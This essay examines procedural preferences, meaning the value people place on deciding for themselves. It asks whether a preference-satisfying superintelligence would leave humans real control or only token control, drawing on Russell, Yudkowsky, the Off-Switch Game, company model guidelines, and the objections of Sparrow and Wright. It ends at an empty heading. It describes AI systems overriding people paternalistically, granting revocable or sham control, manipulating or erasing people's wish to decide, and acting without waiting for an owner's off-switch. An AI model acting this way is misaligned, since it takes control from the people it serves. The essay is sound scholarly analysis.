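# Procedural preferences: how much people value deciding for themselves, and what a superintelligence would owe them

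## What it means to care about who decides

A procedural preference is a preference about who makes a decision, or how it is made, independent of the outcome. Philosophers have discussed such preferences mainly in connection with paternalism, psychologists in connection with fair treatment, and economists in connection with delegation, where owners and managers often keep decisions that someone else would make better. These preferences also raise the question of how much people's wish to decide for themselves would count if a very capable AI could run their affairs better than they can and aimed only to give them what they want.

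The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote in *The Significance of Choice* (1986) that he wanted to choose the furniture and pictures for his apartment himself, even though a decorator or an art expert might do it better. He felt the same way, and more strongly, about his career, his workplace and how he lived.

Someone may turn down a decorator because they think they know best what will suit them, because they distrust a decorator who may earn a commission on furniture, or because they want to choose for themselves. These motives look alike from the outside, and most people probably have a mixture of them, but they respond differently to new facts. Evidence that a person's last few rooms came out badly should weaken the belief that they know best, and a decorator who earns no commission should remove the distrust. Neither fact removes a preference for deciding as such, because that preference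 doesn't depend on how the person expects the room to turn out.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) separated belief from preference by first asking participants to estimate their chance of answering various quiz questions correctly, and a partner's chance of answering a different set correctly. Participants then chose whether to stake a $20 prize on one of their own answers or one of the partner's. If someone gave their own answer a 50 percent chance and the partner's 60 percent, but still bet on their own, overconfidence cannot explain the choice, because the estimates already include any overconfidence. Distrust is also an unlikely explanation, because the partner had no conflicting interest.

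Owens and colleagues also distinguish this preference from the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their chances of success because they feel in control of a chance event. Losing money through such a mistaken belief plainly leaves people worse off, but it is much less clear that knowingly giving up money to keep a choice does.

### Reasons for wanting to choose

Scanlon began by using a restaurant menu to illustrate the instrumental value of choice. Diners usually benefit from ordering for themselves because they can predict fairly well what they will enjoy. This benefit depends on the diner's condition, since someone who is drunk or eager to show off their French predicts badly. It also depends on how good the alternatives to choosing for oneself are. If the cuisine is unfamiliar and the diner's friends know it well, the diner may eat better if a friend orders.

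Other reasons for wanting to choose have nothing to do with prediction. Scanlon wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she was the better judge of what she liked, because his choice would show his feelings about her and the thought he had put into it. He called this demonstrative value. A choice has symbolic value when people expect any competent adult to make it, so that losing it would imply that one is not competent. The diner who would eat better if a friend ordered may still order for themselves, to avoid revealing how little they know about wine. Scanlon did not claim that his categories were complete or that they never overlap.

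Economists tend to group all the non-instrumental value of deciding under one heading, intrinsic value. A decision right is the authority to make a particular choice, such as which of two projects a firm will pursue. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) set out to measure its intrinsic value, which is what the authority is worth to someone beyond the better outcomes it lets them secure. Because this value is defined as a remainder, it may include demonstrative and symbolic value as well as a taste for power over other people. Bartling and colleagues cite Adam Smith, who argued that slave owners in a democracy would never free their slaves because they loved domination too much. Wanting to run one's own life and wanting to run someone else's are both procedural preferences, but anyone trying to satisfy everybody's preferences will find them much harder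 to treat alike than the definition suggests.

### Procedural utility

Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, proposed the broader concept of procedural utility, which is the well-being people get from a procedure itself, beyond what they get from its outcome. One of their first examples is a faculty member who agrees entirely with a decision but is unhappy about it because nobody consulted them properly.

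The concept combines three ideas. First, utility means well-being, such as pleasure and pain or satisfaction with life, whereas most economists since the 1930s have inferred utility only from what people choose. Second, procedures contribute to well-being directly, apart from their results. Third, they do so because people have a sense of self and learn something about their own standing from how others handle a decision. For the psychology, Frey and colleagues drew on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. In that theory, people have innate needs for autonomy (organising their own actions), competence (being capable and effective) and relatedness (being a respected member of a group), and a procedure can serve or frustrate each of them.

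Frey and colleagues listed two sources of procedural utility. People may gain or lose from institutions themselves, for example from living under a democracy or working in a hierarchy, regardless of the outcomes. They also gain or lose from how other people treat them, which institutions influence. Labour law, for example, affects how managers treat staff. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) added activities that people like or dislike for their own sake, such as gambling.

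The main illustration in the 2003 paper is a study of court-ordered arbitration by Lind and colleagues (1993). Litigants in disputes worth up to $800,000 could accept the arbitration award or go to trial. Those who judged the process fair were much more likely to accept, and this judgement predicted acceptance better than the size of the award did. The study is good evidence that people care about procedures when a lot of money is at stake. However, the litigants were responding to a fair hearing and did not set the award themselves, so evidence for procedural utility in general does not yet show that people want to make the final decision.

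A person can also have a procedural preference without gaining procedural utility from it. Someone may insist on deciding where an elderly parent will live and be miserable throughout. The wish to decide counts in full if the aim is to satisfy preferences, but the misery counts against it if the aim is well-being.

Frey and colleagues expected procedures to matter most where people cannot easily leave. A shopper who dislikes one store can go to another, but a litigant cannot pick another court, and moving to another country is expensive. If they are right, people would care especially strongly about procedures under a single system that managed most of their affairs.

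### Counting the procedure as part of the outcome

Much of applied economics defines preferences over results alone, usually sums of money. This approach treats two histories with the same result as equally good, so it cannot represent a wish to be the one who decides. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) objected in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. He distinguished the culmination outcome, which is the final state alone, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it.

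Sen gives the example of a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host assigned them that chair, but will not rush to take it. The culmination outcome is the same either way, since the guest ends up in the same chair. The guest seems confused if we consider only who sits where, but is choosing the best available option once the ranking covers comprehensive outcomes, which include how the guest got the chair.

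This matters because economists test whether behaviour is rational by checking whether it is consistent. Under one common test, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a person who picks A when B is available should, roughly speaking, not pick B on another occasion when A is available. Suppose a tenant keeps a plain sofa they found themselves and turns down a handsome one that a decorator found. A year later, when the decorator has found both, the tenant takes the handsome one. These choices look contradictory to an observer who records only the sofas, but not to one who also records who found them. Frey and Stutzer make the same point about delegation, where people may keep a decision even though they expect a worse result on average.

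Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, extended preference theory so that what people rank includes processes, and showed that the Weak Axiom still holds if certain separability conditions do. He also described dependent non-instrumental value, which fits neither of the usual labels. A process has this kind of value when its value depends on actually bringing about an outcome but does not come from the outcome's worth. Scanlon's anniversary present seems to be an example. His choosing would mean little if the shop were going to send the same necklace whatever he picked, so its value depends on its effect. But he values the choice for its meaning, which a better necklace would not replace. On this view, people who want to decide would not be satisfied with a choice that had no effect.

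Frey and Stutzer report that the economist John Harsanyi thought procedural utility was incompatible with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. Gambling is hard to fit into the theory because a gambler enjoys the risk itself. A preference about who chooses is easier to fit, because a person can include "the plain sofa, which I picked" among the results they rank.

The problem with this solution is that if anything people care about can go into the description of the outcome, the theory can explain any behaviour. Frey and colleagues accept that one may call a procedure an outcome, but they compare their concept to transaction costs. Those are costs like any others, but economists understood them better once they had a name for them. A stronger answer is to hold the ordinary outcomes fixed and see whether people still care about the procedure. Miettinen, Chlass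 and Guth, in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, designed procedures that had the same expected outcomes, or that revealed the same about other people's intentions, and found that participants still preferred some to others.

So a theory that aims to satisfy preferences has no principled reason to leave procedures out. If people rank comprehensive outcomes, then a good life they arranged themselves and an equally good life that a machine arranged for them are different items in the ranking. But the theory must still count results too. Sen, as Frey and colleagues quote him, found it hard to judge how well off people are while ignoring whether charity, taxation or torture made them so. He also pointed out that an economy could respect every libertarian right and still suffer a famine.

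### A formula with two terms

The simplest way to do this is to add them:

*total value = value of the outcome + value of who decided*

A person does best by keeping a decision when the value they place on making it themselves is larger than the amount by which someone else would improve the outcome. That value can be negative. Scanlon, for example, would rather not be the one to choose between a friend and a stranger for a job.

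The control premium is the expected gain a person gives up to keep a decision. In the quiz experiment, if a participant's own answer has a 50 percent chance of being right and their partner's has a 60 percent chance, a bet on their own is worth $10 on average and a bet on the partner's is worth $12. A participant who bets on their own answer therefore pays a control premium of $2. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from these bets.

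The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum of money a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Someone who would swap an even chance of $20 for $9 in cash, but for no less, has a certainty equivalent of $9. Economists need this second measure because most people dislike risk, and keeping a decision can be riskier or safer than giving it away. Owens and colleagues avoided the problem by making every bet pay either $20 or nothing. Bartling and colleagues dealt with it by finding the point at which a person was indifferent between keeping a decision right and delegating it. At that point:

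*certainty equivalent if one keeps control + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent if one delegates*

If a person values the gamble they get by keeping control at $9 and the one they get by delegating at $10.50, the decision right itself must be worth $1.50 to them.

Adding the terms assumes that the value of deciding does not depend on the outcome, which is only approximately true. Frey and colleagues describe two opposing effects. People care more about procedures when the result is bad, as losing litigants do. But after a fair procedure people have only themselves to blame for a bad result, which makes the fairness less welcome. In a representative sample of British workers, Benz and Stutzer (2002) found that having a say over pay was associated with the same gain in pay satisfaction for high and low earners. Simple addition would predict this result, but the two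 effects could also have cancelled out. The formula seems good enough for rough comparisons of size, and less reliable where the outcome is a disaster.

### When the other decider is wiser and trustworthy

A preference-satisfying superintelligence is far more capable than people, and its only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Suppose such a system exists and people have good reason to trust it. For most decisions, they would then be wrong to believe that they know best. Their instrumental reason for choosing would become a reason to let the system choose, just as it favored letting the other party order in the restaurant with the unfamiliar cuisine. The system might still ask people what they like, because their answers are evidence about what they will enjoy, but it could do so without being bound by those answers. The case for leaving people the final say would have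 to rest on the second term of the formula, and that term must outweigh a gap in outcomes that grows as the system improves.

These are strong assumptions. People who could not check the system's competence or aims would have instrumental reasons to keep control even without a procedural preference.

Scanlon's account of paternalism suggests which parts of the second term would last. He thought that restricting people's choices for their own good is likely to seem justified when a wrong choice risks serious loss, when people's own choices protect them poorly, when little demonstrative value is at stake, and when the tendency to err is so common that the law brands no group as inferior. Compared with a superintelligence's choices, people's own would protect them poorly in almost every area, and this would be true of everyone. Symbolic value might therefore fall, since nobody need be embarrassed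 to know less about wine than a machine that knows more than every sommelier. It might also rise, if people took the arrangement as a verdict on humanity as a whole. Demonstrative value seems more likely to last, since an anniversary present means something because of who chose it, however well a machine would have chosen.

Real deference to people's wish to decide means leaving them the final say on decisions that matter, even where the system would choose better. A patient who refuses the recommended treatment goes without it, and a town that votes for the worse bridge gets it. A token concession gives people only trivial, apparent or easily withdrawn control, such as a choice of the bridge's colour, a vote that the system has already steered, or a veto that is removed once somebody uses it. A system that applied the two-term formula one decision at a time would hand over the trivial decisions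 first, because people lose least by getting those wrong. It would hand over the important ones only if people's wish to decide them grew along with the harm from deciding them badly.

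## The case that people's wish to decide would keep them in charge

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine whose only aim was to satisfy human preferences would leave people in control of their lives, because they want that control. He made the argument in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Robert Wiblin about Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). The book proposes three principles for designing AI: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

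Russell compared his first principle with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the third of which tells a robot to preserve its own existence. He thinks designers don't need that law, because a machine that exists to help people already has a reason to stay in working order. He thinks autonomy doesn't need its own rule either, because it also follows from the objective. People, he argues, "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled", or to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own abilities. A machine that satisfies preferences has to count this one too, so it "would only intervene to the extent that human autonomy is preserved". Sometimes it would refuse to help. Russell's example was that parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces so that the child will learn.

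Wiblin found something "interestingly patronizing" in that image, and Russell largely agreed. He said that people are not the machines' children and don't want to be. If anything they are the parents, since they are supposed to be in charge, but in his example the machine treats them as children. He knew of no relationship in nature or human society that would be a better model, and concluded that people would have to work this one out from scratch.

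The example goes wrong because Russell uses "autonomy" to mean both being able to do something oneself and having the final say. Someone who asks for help with their shoelaces and doesn't get it keeps the ability to tie them but loses the final say. If they had asked the machine in advance to refuse, as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, the refusal would carry out their own choice. Otherwise the machine is acting on its own view of what will be good for them, which is what a person with a strong procedural preference objects to. A machine that deferred to people would let them decide how much help they get, even if they chose more than is good for their skills.

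A final say is worth little to people who no longer have the skills to use it. In his summary of the book, Wiblin raised the concern that children who never expect to need a job may not grow up sharp and informed enough to work out what they want AI systems to do. Russell pointed to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people spend their time on remote lectures. He estimated that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to, and he thought the habit might decay quickly once they no longer had to. He called such a future a disaster and mentioned it alongside nuclear war and climate change.

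Russell's inference also requires the machine to discover that people want autonomy, but their behaviour may suggest otherwise. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude for signs that the AI was undermining people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate conversations with these signs more favourably than others. A machine that took those ratings at face value would conclude that people like having their judgement replaced. Russell's argument therefore depends heavily on the words "in the long run", because the machine has to distinguish what people welcome in the moment from what they would want on reflection.

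### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what a system should do about that difference. He imagined that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands Fred box A gives him what he asked for but does not really help him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", and proposed that a superintelligence should act on the volition of humankind as a whole. Roughly, it would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

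The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere, taking into account how many people hold them and how strongly. Yudkowsky later illustrated this in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Nearly everyone would want to be safe from a rogue AI that turns people into paperclips, so the system should prevent that, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. People might therefore keep deciding much of ordinary life for themselves, even if nobody cared who decided.

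Yudkowsky also expected people to care about deciding for themselves. He mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but attach no value to liberty, and described that outcome as the loss of humankind's future. One of his stated aims was to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", and he thought the proposal contained "an intrinsic switchover to a direct voting system". He reasoned that direct voting is a bad idea now only because people's decisions so often conflict with what they would want if they understood more. As people learn and mature, this conflict shrinks, until a person's actual vote matches their volition and can settle the matter. The handover follows from the definition, so it doesn't need a special rule.

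In the meantime, Yudkowsky guessed, people would want the system to choose a small set of background rules that worked like laws of nature, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. Ageing is one such rule in the present world, and he would happily replace it. The rules should be few enough for people to learn and clear enough for them to predict what will happen and make plans. He also guessed that people would want the system to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing "humanity's work on our behalf". He thought it should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, since they ought to invent their own philosophies. He saw the arrangement as giving humanity time to grow up.

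Yudkowsky deliberately left the background rules out of the system's initial design. He said that they were guesses and that such rules are harder to remove than to add. If people would want them, the system should be able to work that out. So he did not promise people self-determination, though he predicted that they would still choose it if they knew more.

Yudkowsky's proposal also puts people in charge collectively rather than individually. He considered starting with a system that would follow each individual's volition, but rejected it because a collective system could later turn itself into an individual one and the reverse was impossible. He accepted that a majority might therefore coerce a minority, and that he might be in the minority himself. When a questioner said that this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that either humanity has the power to determine the outcome or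 the programmers do. Someone who wants to choose their own career would be free to do so only if enough other people's extrapolated wishes favored giving people that freedom.

The move to direct voting might also take a very long time. In the later version, the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows and can think as fast as it does. Ordinary people's decisions might therefore never match their volitions, and people would take full charge only by becoming nearly superintelligent themselves.

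The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same aim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought people might resent losing their autonomy even to a system that was perfectly benevolent and free of human failings such as arrogance. They might prefer to shape their own destiny and sometimes fumble, with the superintelligence as a safety net against catastrophe. Because Bostrom sets aside all worries about the system's competence and motives, his argument rests only on the preference for deciding. He noted that Yudkowsky's proposal allows the safety-net arrangement but does not guarantee it. Extrapolated humanity might ask for a paternalistic AI, a democratic world government, or a share of resources for each person to use as they liked while the system prevented theft and assault.

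### Deference that fades and deference that lasts

A machine might leave decisions to people because it doesn't know what they want, or because it knows that they want to decide. Russell's three principles provide for both reasons. The machine would behave the same way at first in either case, but as it learns what people want, only the second reason would keep it leaving decisions to them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is unsure what its owner wants would defer to them. The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to its owner, and it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or tell the owner its plan and wait, leaving the owner free to switch it off. The owner knows U, and switches the robot off if U is negative and otherwise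 lets it go ahead.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). Waiting is worth 6, because the owner lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. In general:

*value of waiting = average of U, counting every negative U as zero*

Suppose a robot's owner allows an action only if U, its value to the owner, is positive. The expected value of letting the owner decide is then never lower than that of acting at once or switching off, and it is higher whenever U could be positive or negative. The robot leaves the off switch working because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks.

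Once the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are worth the same, so it has no reason to wait. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to act without waiting. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is worth 10, with a 5 percent chance that it is worth −10, and the owner judges correctly 80 percent of the time. Acting at once is worth 9, while waiting is worth only 7.5, mainly because the owner would often block a good action by mistake. A superintelligence that understood people very well would be in this position most of the time. Wiblin gives a small example of the same change in his introduction for 80,000 Hours, apparently without meaning it as a warning. He said people would pay more for an assistant that learned their preferences about meetings accurately, because it could then schedule the meetings entirely by itself.

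Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the owner no preference about who decides. Suppose instead that the owner values the final say at *c*, and the robot is certain its action is worth 10. If the owner judges correctly 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 8 plus *c*, so the robot should wait whenever *c* is more than 2. This applies the two-term formula for outcomes and control to another setting. Learning more about the owner improves the robot's estimate of *c* but does not reduce *c* itself. The switch also has to work, at least if people value only choices that have an effect.

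Some uncertainty about what people want might also last. Yudkowsky wrote that parts of humanity's future may depend on decisions people have not yet made, and that the system should keep those options open and wait. A machine can't learn a preference that doesn't exist yet, and someone choosing between two careers may come to want one of them partly by choosing it. If many important choices are like this, even a machine that knew everything about people's present wishes would have a reason to wait. But it might still predict how the person would choose, and the argument would then work only if people care about making the choice themselves.

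Russell seems to rely on both kinds of deference. He told Wiblin that people have to retain control from their own point of view. But he also said one could argue that a more equal partnership would be better for humans in the long run if they had "mathematical trust" that the machines were working only in their interest. So at least part of his case for human control comes from a lack of trust that better evidence could remove.

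### Making human agency a separate value

The developers of today's leading models do not rely on the models to infer that people want to stay in charge. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a revision that organised this guidance around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That covers both of the things that Russell's shoelace example did not separate.

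OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Such a model would replace the person's judgement with its own, and OpenAI sees a risk of "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them think it over. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

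Yudkowsky's system would do almost the opposite. "If we scream, the rules change", he wrote, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". His advice for dealings between humans, though, was close to OpenAI's. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision is final, because people predict each other's wishes badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence called for different precautions. The disagreement depends on whether poor prediction is the only thing wrong with acting on someone's predicted decision. If it is, OpenAI's rule is a sensible precaution for imperfect models and should lapse as they improve. If people also want to decide for themselves, even a perfect prediction would not be a substitute for letting them do so.

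OpenAI has gone further than respecting individual users. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) include a commitment that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and Mowshowitz found those principles unchanged in the new version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously, because the company values human autonomy. OpenAI has thus chosen not to build a small version of the preference-satisfying superintelligence, out of regard for the same preference for autonomy that Russell expects such a machine to respect.

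In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make, and their right to decide matters within their own lives. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, because training is imperfect and Claude may have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic expects to give its models more room to act on their own as trust in them grows, so oversight that rests on this uncertainty could fade. The respect for people's choices would still apply, because it does not depend on Claude being wrong.

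Making agency a separate value protects it if a model misreads what people want, for instance by learning from those favourable ratings. But designers can choose the wrong values, or describe the right ones badly. Yudkowsky distrusted lists of principles for this reason, and said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights he would get at least three wrong. A written value can also be outweighed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict, so a model has to weigh agency against preventing harm. These documents show what two companies want from the models they sell today, which is weak evidence about what a superintelligence with a single aim would do.

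The companies' leaders have begun to argue about the more distant case. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think they should in many cases. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation "the silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) considered how people could keep control of their institutions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the report's framing uncharitable at best and noted that Amodei had rejected it. He also doubted that anyone opposed to a handover had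 a workable alternative other than not building superintelligence.

According to Mills, Amodei has said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases they will want to keep control, even if they make worse decisions. He accepts that control can be worth some loss in outcomes, but suggests that it is rarely worth lives. People who favour handing over life-critical decisions often cite self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once the statistics show that they are safer. A passenger in such a car gives up the steering but still chooses where to go. People could hand over many tasks in this way and remain in charge, provided that they kept the decisions they cared about most.

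## The case that people would get only small or revocable control

A superintelligence that aims to satisfy people's preferences might not let them keep the decisions they care about most. If it found that they want other things more than they want to decide for themselves, it might leave them only trivial choices. Even if it left them a great deal of control, they would have it only because the system allowed it, and someone who wants to run their own life might not accept that arrangement as doing so.

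Yudkowsky mentioned Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) as a warning. In the story, Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town and finds that sleek black humanoids have opened a rival shop. Their motto is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. One of them asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their service. He says he would rather run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid tells him that he may consult his lawyer, but that their Prime Directive makes what he wants impossible.

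That same day, lawyers in the capital are giving up their practices. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. Another humanoid stops Underhill for running a red light and tells him driving is too dangerous for humans. The humanoids are polite throughout and say they do not punish anyone. But Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that when people find this protection frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel.

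The humanoids aim for safety and happiness, so they can ignore Underhill's wish to look after himself. In the two-term formula, they set the value of who decides at zero. A preference-satisfying superintelligence couldn't set it at zero, because Underhill has just stated that preference. But it might still give him little more than the lawyer the humanoids offer.

### Four routes to a token concession

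Four arguments lead to that conclusion. They don't depend on each other, so a system could follow one for some decisions and another for the rest.

The simplest is that better outcomes outweigh the wish to decide:

1. The system leaves a decision to a person only if the value they place on making it is greater than the improvement the system could make.
2. For decisions that matter, the improvement is greater.
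3. So the system leaves people only the decisions that matter little.

Suppose Underhill would give up $5,000 a year to keep running his business. He keeps it if the humanoids could earn $2,000 a year more by running it, but loses it if they could earn $50,000 more. The argument depends on its second premise, which fails if the amount he would give up to keep deciding grows along with the improvement.

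The next argument treats the wish as a product of error:

1. People want to decide mainly because they think they will choose well, or because they fear that someone else will serve them badly.
2. When a preference rests on a false belief, the system goes by what the person would want without that belief.
3. If people understood how capable and trustworthy the system was, most of their wish to decide would disappear.
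4. So the system has little reason to leave decisions to them.

The second premise is Yudkowsky's reason for handing Fred box B when he has asked for box A. It is easy to accept in that case because Fred wants the box only for the diamond. The third premise holds only if people likewise want to decide merely as a means to something else, so the argument fails for anyone who wants to decide for its own sake.

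A system that expected to find errors might also see them where there were none. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, discusses a patient who refuses a treatment because they fear the pain, although they know the treatment would be better for them overall. Wright thinks the economic model of choice can explain this refusal only as a mistake that the patient would correct with better information. A system using that model might decide that the patient "really" wants the treatment, even though the patient already has the information and still refuses.

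A system could also accept that the wish is real and look for the least expensive way to satisfy it:

1. People are content if they feel in control, or if they control a few small things.
2. The system can arrange this at almost no cost to outcomes.
3. A system that satisfies preferences as fully as possible gives up no more in outcomes than it has to.
4. So it gives people the feeling of control, or a few small choices, and decides the rest.

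This argument depends mostly on its first premise, which covers two claims. One is that a small amount of real control is enough to satisfy people, as when a child who has picked the bedtime story goes to bed without an argument. The other is that people care more about feeling in control than about having control. But if people want their choices to have an effect, a control that does nothing leaves that preference unsatisfied, even if they never find out. A system that aimed to satisfy preferences could not ignore this, though one that aimed only at contentment could.

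The last argument is that the system could change what people want:

1. The system can influence people's preferences.
2. It has no more reason to satisfy a preference than to remove it.
3. Removing the wish to decide would often cost less than satisfying it.
4. So it removes the wish, and then has no reason to leave people any control.

Brain surgery is the crude way to do this. As the salesman who quits suggests, the humanoids could do it more gently by making themselves so convenient that people lose interest in doing things for themselves. The argument needs the second premise, which is hard to defend because people have preferences about their own future. Most people would presumably object to a plan to make them docile, so the plan would frustrate a preference they have now. The system would have to disregard this objection or decide that many years of contentment outweighed it.

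People might also give up control without any such plan. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligence that has authority over only a few areas of government. Legislatures see how well it does and hand it other areas, one lawful vote at a time. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it steps outside its mandate, does well, and gets approval afterwards. The boundaries between areas are vague, and a system that notices how one problem affects another will keep finding reasons to cross them. People may want each step at the time, yet they could end up deciding much less than they would have agreed to at the start.

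Even if all four arguments failed and the system left important decisions to people, it would do so because its calculation favored doing so. If it became better at medicine, or found that people cared less about choosing their own treatment than it had thought, it could take those decisions back.

### Sparrow's objection

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people living under a superintelligence are unfree, no matter how much it lets them do. He takes his idea of freedom from republicanism, a political tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and that Philip Pettit has done the most to revive.

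Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on a master's will even if an easygoing master let them do as they liked. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that an agent dominates a person's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will, even if it never does. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

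Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire people for speaking out about the government but lets everyone say what they like at election time. In Pettit's terms, the workers have latitude but not liberty, because they speak with the employer's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls the underlying idea the robustness requirement. To be free, people must be safe from interference even if the powerful change their minds.

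Sparrow applies this to a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". A dog with a kind owner may go anywhere in the house, but only for as long as the owner allows. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out Sparrow's argument in steps. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in their choices, and they could not control whether it did. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

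Sparrow argues that a friendly system that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He takes a stronger objection from Russell, that the system could ask people what they want and then carry it out, as civil servants carry out the decisions of a legislature. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks a government is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can remove it when it fails to convince them. If the system is as capable as its designers expect, nobody could remove it. Rost makes the related point that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by tightening a mandate or replacing officials. Such reforms cannot address domination that comes from the gap in ability itself.

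Sparrow concludes that making a superintelligence friendly would not solve the problem. He thinks that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to stop that research. He allows that people might do well to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but says they should see the prospect as a threat.

His argument is about what makes people free, whether or not they care about being free. A superintelligence that satisfies preferences would have to take that freedom into account only if people do care about it, and some may not. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. Others want what Isaiah Berlin described in a passage from *Two Concepts of Liberty* that Isocracy reproduces: "I wish my life and decisions to depend on myself". No ruler can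 grant that wish, because whatever the person receives still depends on the ruler.

This creates an unusual problem for a system whose only aim is to satisfy preferences. It can satisfy most wishes by acting, and the wish to make a particular decision by standing back. But its power frustrates the wish for independence, however it uses that power. Neither real deference nor a token concession satisfies that wish, although real deference is still much better to live under. Republicans can agree that it is better, since Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees.

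### The Kantian objection

Russell's machine would model people as ranking possible future lives, and Wright objects to this way of modeling them. Following Immanuel Kant, Wright argues that people do more than pursue what they happen to prefer. They can keep an important promise because they ought to, and they are responsible for their choices in a way that other animals are not. Kant called the capacity to act from respect for moral law a person's "humanity", and based people's rights on it. According to Wright, a machine that models people as bearers of preferences fails to respect them even before it does anything to them.

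Wright thinks a patient who refuses treatment out of fear of the pain is acting irrationally, because they know they should have it. A preference-satisfying machine might force or manipulate them into having the treatment. If they had a strong preference against manipulation, Wright says, the machine would at best treat them like a child who refuses her medicine. It would try to reduce their fear until they stopped protesting, because it valued their agreement only as a way of getting them treated. Wright's Kantian machine would respect the refusal first, and only then try to help with the fear.

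Giving more weight to the wish to decide would not fully answer this objection. A machine that weighed the patient's wish very heavily would leave them untreated, as Wright wants, but only because the wish outweighed the medical benefit. It would show less respect to a patient who cared less about deciding. Kantians think that people are owed respect however much they value it, and that even a large medical benefit doesn't remove that obligation.

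Wright's conclusion is less drastic than Sparrow's. Wright would still build an autonomous machine to help people achieve their aims, but would have it treat them as people who choose their own ends. Sparrow would presumably still see that machine as a master, even if it respected people.

Defenders of Russell's approach can say that it leaves out less than Wright suggests. Once a ranking covers comprehensive outcomes, as Sen proposed, it can include keeping a promise or having the final say over one's own body. Wright's machine also has to interpret what patients say and do, since it must infer that a patient has chosen their own happiness as an end but has not chosen the treatment. The two machines would often behave alike. They would differ when the stakes were high enough to outweigh the patient's wish, and in how they treated people who don't mind someone else deciding for them. Many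 patients may care only whether the doctor stops when they say no, and not about the doctor's reasons for stopping.

### Could the system bind itself?

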